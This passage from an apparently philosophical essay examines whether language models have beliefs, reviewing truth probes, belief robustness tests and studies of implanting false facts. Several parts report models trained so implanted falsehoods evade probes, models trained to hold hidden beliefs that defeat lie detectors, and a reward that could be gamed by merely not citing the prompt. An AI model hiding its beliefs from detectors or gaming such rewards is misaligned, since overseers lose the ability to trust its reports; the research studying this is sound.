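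On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The rate started low partly because the original model often cited the prompt when it used the facts. In a smaller check, it acted on them in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Training therefore taught the model to use the facts more often and to stop citing the prompt. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public collections.

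The model had not read any documents about the new facts, so it could not have learned their consequences that way. Yet except for events after the cutoff, it used the facts in causal questions and numerical estimates nearly as often as models finetuned on documents about each fact. This shows that the model can draw such consequences when the fact is in the prompt, but not that the models tested by Slocum and colleagues drew them from facts stored in their weights, which is much harder for language models.

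The beliefs, if they were beliefs, were also less robust. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model backed down more often than models finetuned on documents about the same fact. Its beliefs about events after the cutoff were unusually weak, although falsehoods about such events had been the easiest to hide from the probes in the earlier study. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that a model that knows nothing else about an event will treat the prompt as its source.

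Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it when it acted on a fact without mentioning the prompt. The measured rate of belief rose again, and on some tests it matched that of document finetuning. But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so a model could get it by no longer mentioning the prompt, while treating the fact as it had before. They warn that after this kind of training, a high score may no longer indicate belief.

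For a check that the reward did not directly target, they translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained models, they appeared about as rarely for false facts as for true ones. The trained models may have come to treat the false facts as true, or they may merely have stopped assessing whatever appeared in that part of the prompt.

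## Do the internal states of language models meet the tests for belief?

Slocum and colleagues' probes usually classified implanted falsehoods as true, as they would if the models believed them. But a probe only finds a pattern in a model's activations, and that pattern may distinguish true sentences from false ones without the model relying on it.

### How a probe for truth works

To build a probe for truth, researchers give a language model sentences that they know to be true or false. They record its activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. The probe receives only these numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero counts as "true". Training adjusts the weights until the probe sorts most of the sentences correctly.

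Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose a model had only two. The first is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The second is positive when a sentence names a city together with its own country, whether or not the sentence says that the city is there. If researchers train the probe only on sentences without the word "not", both numbers predict the right answer, and the probe will rely mostly on the larger one. Here it learns weights of 1 and 3:

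| Sentence | Activations | Total | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1, 3 | 10 | True (right) |
| Paris is in Australia | −1, −3 | −10 | False (right) |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1, −3 | −8 | False (wrong) |
| Paris is not in France | −1, 3 | 8 | True (wrong) |

The probe correctly classifies every sentence of the kind it was trained on, but it mostly detects whether the two names go together. It would classify those sentences just as well if none of the model's activations represented truth.

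Other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can train probes only on sentences whose truth is settled, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the true ones tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that sorted every sentence correctly might be detecting one of these properties instead of truth.

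A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) illustrates this with Li and colleagues' Othello network. A powerful probe could recover the past moves from the activations and compute the board state from them, even if the network never did. Changing the activations ruled this out, because the network's moves changed to match.

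Researchers can test truth probes the same way, by shifting a model's activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites an experiment in which interventions along a truth direction made models more truthful. This suggests that the models use these activations when answering questions, but a belief would have many other uses too.

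### What newer probes can do

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods. They found that probes trained on sentences labelled true or false, none of which contained a negation, did poorly on negated sentences. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The second method used no labels and looked for a pattern that gave consistent answers, such as opposite answers for a sentence and its negation. It was also unreliable, perhaps because many properties besides truth are consistent in this way.

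Later probes handle negation much better. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) designed a probe that sorted simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the early failures came more from the models than from the probes, and tested models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true, like the probe in the table. From the middle layers on, it classified both affirmative and negated sentences well. The model apparently needs several layers to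 take account of "not".

One of their results suggests that models represent truth in a similar way across subjects. A probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" also worked on sentences about cities, including negated ones. It scored a random true sentence above a random false one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An association between two names can't explain this result.

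But the probes did worse when a sentence took several steps to check. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 57% on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 82%, so the model had some information about the answer, but not in the form the first probe had learned. Asking the model whether a sentence was correct also changed the truth direction for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

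Probes are also unreliable when models say things they do not believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who deny well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight earlier probes on the models' answers, and many failed. A probe may be tracking what the character would believe, so it is unclear whether it detects the model's beliefs or the character's.

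### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Does it express inferential promiscuity? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right where the model should know the answer | No, since false beliefs can feed inference as widely as true ones |
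| Coherence | The state is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | Only in part |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read the state in the same way on every subject | No |
| Use | The model relies on the state, with other information, to decide what to write | Yes, if it can do so on almost any subject |

Coherence requires, among other things, that a method that detects belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" also work for the two sentences joined by "and". This resembles Evans's requirement that thoughts recombine. But a system could mark every combination of sentences consistently without using the marks for anything else. Promiscuous beliefs can also conflict, as David Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton did.

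Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly for practical reasons. If a model represented truth differently on every subject, researchers could not tell what it believed about a new subject. A single representation of truth would also help explain how a model reasons across subjects, but a model with several might reason just as widely.

The use criterion comes closest to promiscuity. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a hypothetical case in which someone who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the $50 one. If researchers shift its internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" toward false, and it now recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", it was using that state. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has comprehensive tests for use. To test promiscuity, researchers would have to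 change one such state and look for effects on the model's answers about many subjects, including effects that depend on an arbitrary conditional.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence of use. They gave two models factual questions along with false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York. Amplifying one of the competing answers in a model's activations while it reasoned steered its final answer 67% to 85% of the time. But they amplified a concept, such as New York, rather than a representation of New York as the capital of France. Doing so may make the model say "New York" without making it believe anything about the city.

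### Familiar patterns of reasoning

Fodor held that mental representations must affect behaviour in the ways people expect when they explain one another's actions, as when Ani buys salmon because she wants fish. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet this condition to a considerable degree. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave GPT-4 stories about a bundle of cloth on a stick that someone had made to wipe up a spill. Like people, GPT-4 was less willing to call the object a mop if anything about it was wrong, but the object's structure and how someone used it mattered more than why it was made.

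Reasoning well about mops does not show inferential promiscuity, since Hurley's monkey could reason well about rank and nothing else. Another example is closer to what Stich had in mind. Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers and found that it combined separately stored facts. They also found that it used the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

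Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge counterevidence, including the reversal curse. The Othello network may also choose its moves with thousands of special-purpose rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that there may be no exact answer to how closely a system must match human reasoning to have beliefs.

They conclude that language models represent the world, but that whether the models have beliefs remains an open question. On most theories, beliefs must guide action in a reasonably stable way, but small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that some of its inconsistent answers are lies.

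They also consider Helton's view that beliefs must be open to revision. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can respond to evidence within a conversation. They suggest that on Helton's view, the states a model forms during a conversation could be beliefs even if the facts stored in its weights are not. Those stored facts could still guide inference. If so, a stored fact could be fully promiscuous without being a belief.

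### Can one degree of belief explain many decisions?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do, setting aside what happens inside them. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher result.

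For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision. One decision was whether to take a bet that would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one third. Another prompt contained an instruction to act if the probability was above 33%, and a third described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm. A model with a consistent degree of belief should make the same choice in response to all three of these prompts.

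Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number, z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief in each case. For each decision, they used the formula

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The values of a and b could differ between prompts but not between cases, and b had to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made the action more likely. They estimated z from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict its answers to others.

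For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their choices often depended on whether the prompt described a bet, a threshold or the costs of errors. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, the probability a model stated when asked was over 90% as useful for prediction as all its other answers together.

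The bets resemble Ani's bet with her brother about salmon. The model combines a judgement about kidneys with a rule it has just read to reach a conclusion about points. This is the kind of flexibility Stich described, though every decision in the experiment depended directly on the same question. Every prompt also included the patient's details, so the model could have worked out the probability afresh each time and may have had no lasting belief about the patient.

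A model's degree of belief also changed as it reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to its weights. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

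### Do any commitments hold firm?

People treat some beliefs as fixed because so much else depends on them. For example, someone who stopped believing that the Earth is round would also have to rethink time zones, navigation and astronomy. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold on to such beliefs under pressure. They argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 about the shape of the Earth, the Moon landings, evolution, the capital of Spain, and whether 2 + 2 = 4.

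They appealed to trust and friendship, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but they offered no evidence against these facts. Every model eventually gave up a fact it had defended at first, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted the social pressure but gave way to arguments about the limits of their knowledge.

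This shows only that each model could fail, because Sokol and colleagues held five conversations for each model and fact and counted a failure if the model gave way in any of them. They did not test people, who might also say strange things after a long argument with a persistent philosopher. The models may sometimes have been playing along, although the researchers told them not to and excluded openly hypothetical answers.

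Giving up a belief also does not show that it was never inferentially promiscuous. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described horizons as boundaries and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. It could evidently draw conclusions from its new position, as Sanjay could from the supposition that whales are fish. The models lacked firmness, since they withdrew a well-supported claim when they could have kept it and admitted that they had no answer to the argument.

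### Does promiscuity have to be inside the model?

Philosophers who follow Fodor or Dretske think a belief is an internal state with the right role. On this view, a model's answers are only evidence of what its internal states can do. Even if the model reasons well in writing, researchers have to show that a stored fact contributes to the reasoning. This is easier if something like propositional modularity holds, because they can then change one fact at a time.

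Eric Schwitzgebel instead ties belief to patterns in how someone is disposed to act, think and feel. On this view, it matters little whether a model combines facts in its layers or in the text it writes, as long as its overall behaviour fits the pattern. The reversal curse would still count against a belief, because it leaves a gap in what the model can say. Schwitzgebel accepts that a pattern may fit only partly, in which case neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right. His patterns also include conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to learn that one was wrong, so a model without experience could match only part of them.

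Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ascribe beliefs to language models more readily. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that answering implies knowledge and knowledge implies belief. On their view, we can ascribe beliefs to a model without first finding promiscuous states inside it, and its mistakes in reasoning no more rule out belief than people's mistakes do. But a talking thermometer also answers a question in some sense, and few people would say that it believes anything. One natural explanation is that its reading leads only to the announcement, so we may still need promiscuity to tell which answers express beliefs.

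Thomas Hofweber and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not others. They measure how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it assigns to its next words. On this approach, a model that accepts p and "if p then q" but rejects q has made a mistake, as a person would have. A model may therefore have beliefs even if it sometimes fails to draw the right inferences from them.

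Other philosophers deny that models have beliefs, often arguing that a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the truth may help it do so. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who had more descendants, yet people know a good deal.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, researchers cannot treat a model's sentences as straightforward statements of what it believes. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that whether a model's output is meaningful is a separate question from whether it has beliefs. Someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs, even if their utterances mean nothing. A model's internal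 states could be inferentially promiscuous even if its words meant nothing. Evidence that such states produce plans would also cast doubt on the claim that models lack the intentions needed for meaning.

Stich could tell that stored rules of grammar are inferentially isolated without examining a brain, so his test does not require looking inside a model. Looking inside is most useful when behaviour doesn't make clear which state produced an answer, for example when a model might be recalling a conclusion instead of inferring it.

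### Could a language model share a human belief?

Even if a model has a promiscuous state that leads it to say "salmon are fish", that state may not be the belief that Ani has. A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted a salmon. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate two people's messages. They argue that when one of the people describes a new catapult, the octopus has no idea what it is.

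Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent, but they doubt that lack of perception is decisive. Salmon cause people to write about salmon, and that writing affects the model's activations. Many current models also process images. An atomist who accepts such indirect causes can say that the model shares Ani's belief, however strange its other beliefs are.

For a holist, a lack of perception matters mainly if it changes the surrounding beliefs. Stich's example of Helen Keller suggests that people can share beliefs despite great differences in perception. But Keller could still touch and smell things, so her case does not settle whether a model that has only text could share beliefs with people.

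A language model can learn some relations among concepts from text alone. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers showed GPT-3 how names for shades of red matched numerical colour codes, and it could then match codes to names for shades of blue. The relations among its colour concepts were evidently somewhat like those among people's. But the same relations could hold among other properties, so these relations alone cannot make a concept stand for blue.

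Strict holism implies that no model shares Ani's belief, but it also implies that Sanjay doesn't. Stich's milder version is more useful here. Most of what a capable model says about salmon agrees with what people say, whereas Mrs. T could no longer say what an assassination was. So in many conversations it would be reasonable to say that the model believes salmon are fish. A molecularist would check fewer things, such as whether the model takes fish to be animals. Both views can allow that the model has many unusual beliefs about other things.

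A model's surrounding beliefs are harder to identify. The same model can play a scientist defending astronomy in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in the next. If everything it says in every role expresses one body of beliefs, that body is full of contradictions, and Davidson thought that states that did not largely fit together would not be beliefs at all. If each role has its own body of beliefs, the scientist and the conspiracy theorist may mean somewhat different things by "the Moon landing", although both run on the same weights.

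Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, a system quasi-believes that salmon are fish if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really has it. This avoids the dispute over whether belief requires consciousness or a special kind of internal state, but an interpreter still has to decide what the system quasi-believes. Smolin and Wilder's number might be a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, or that a doctor would diagnose it. To tell which, an interpreter could ask the model about patients whose disease doctors often miss, but the answers would also depend on what the model quasi-believes about doctors.

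An atomist can say that surrounding beliefs are only evidence of what someone believes, but this is harder to say about quasi-beliefs than about ordinary beliefs. If quasi-believing something is just being interpretable in a certain way, then whatever the best interpretation must take into account also helps determine the content of the quasi-belief.
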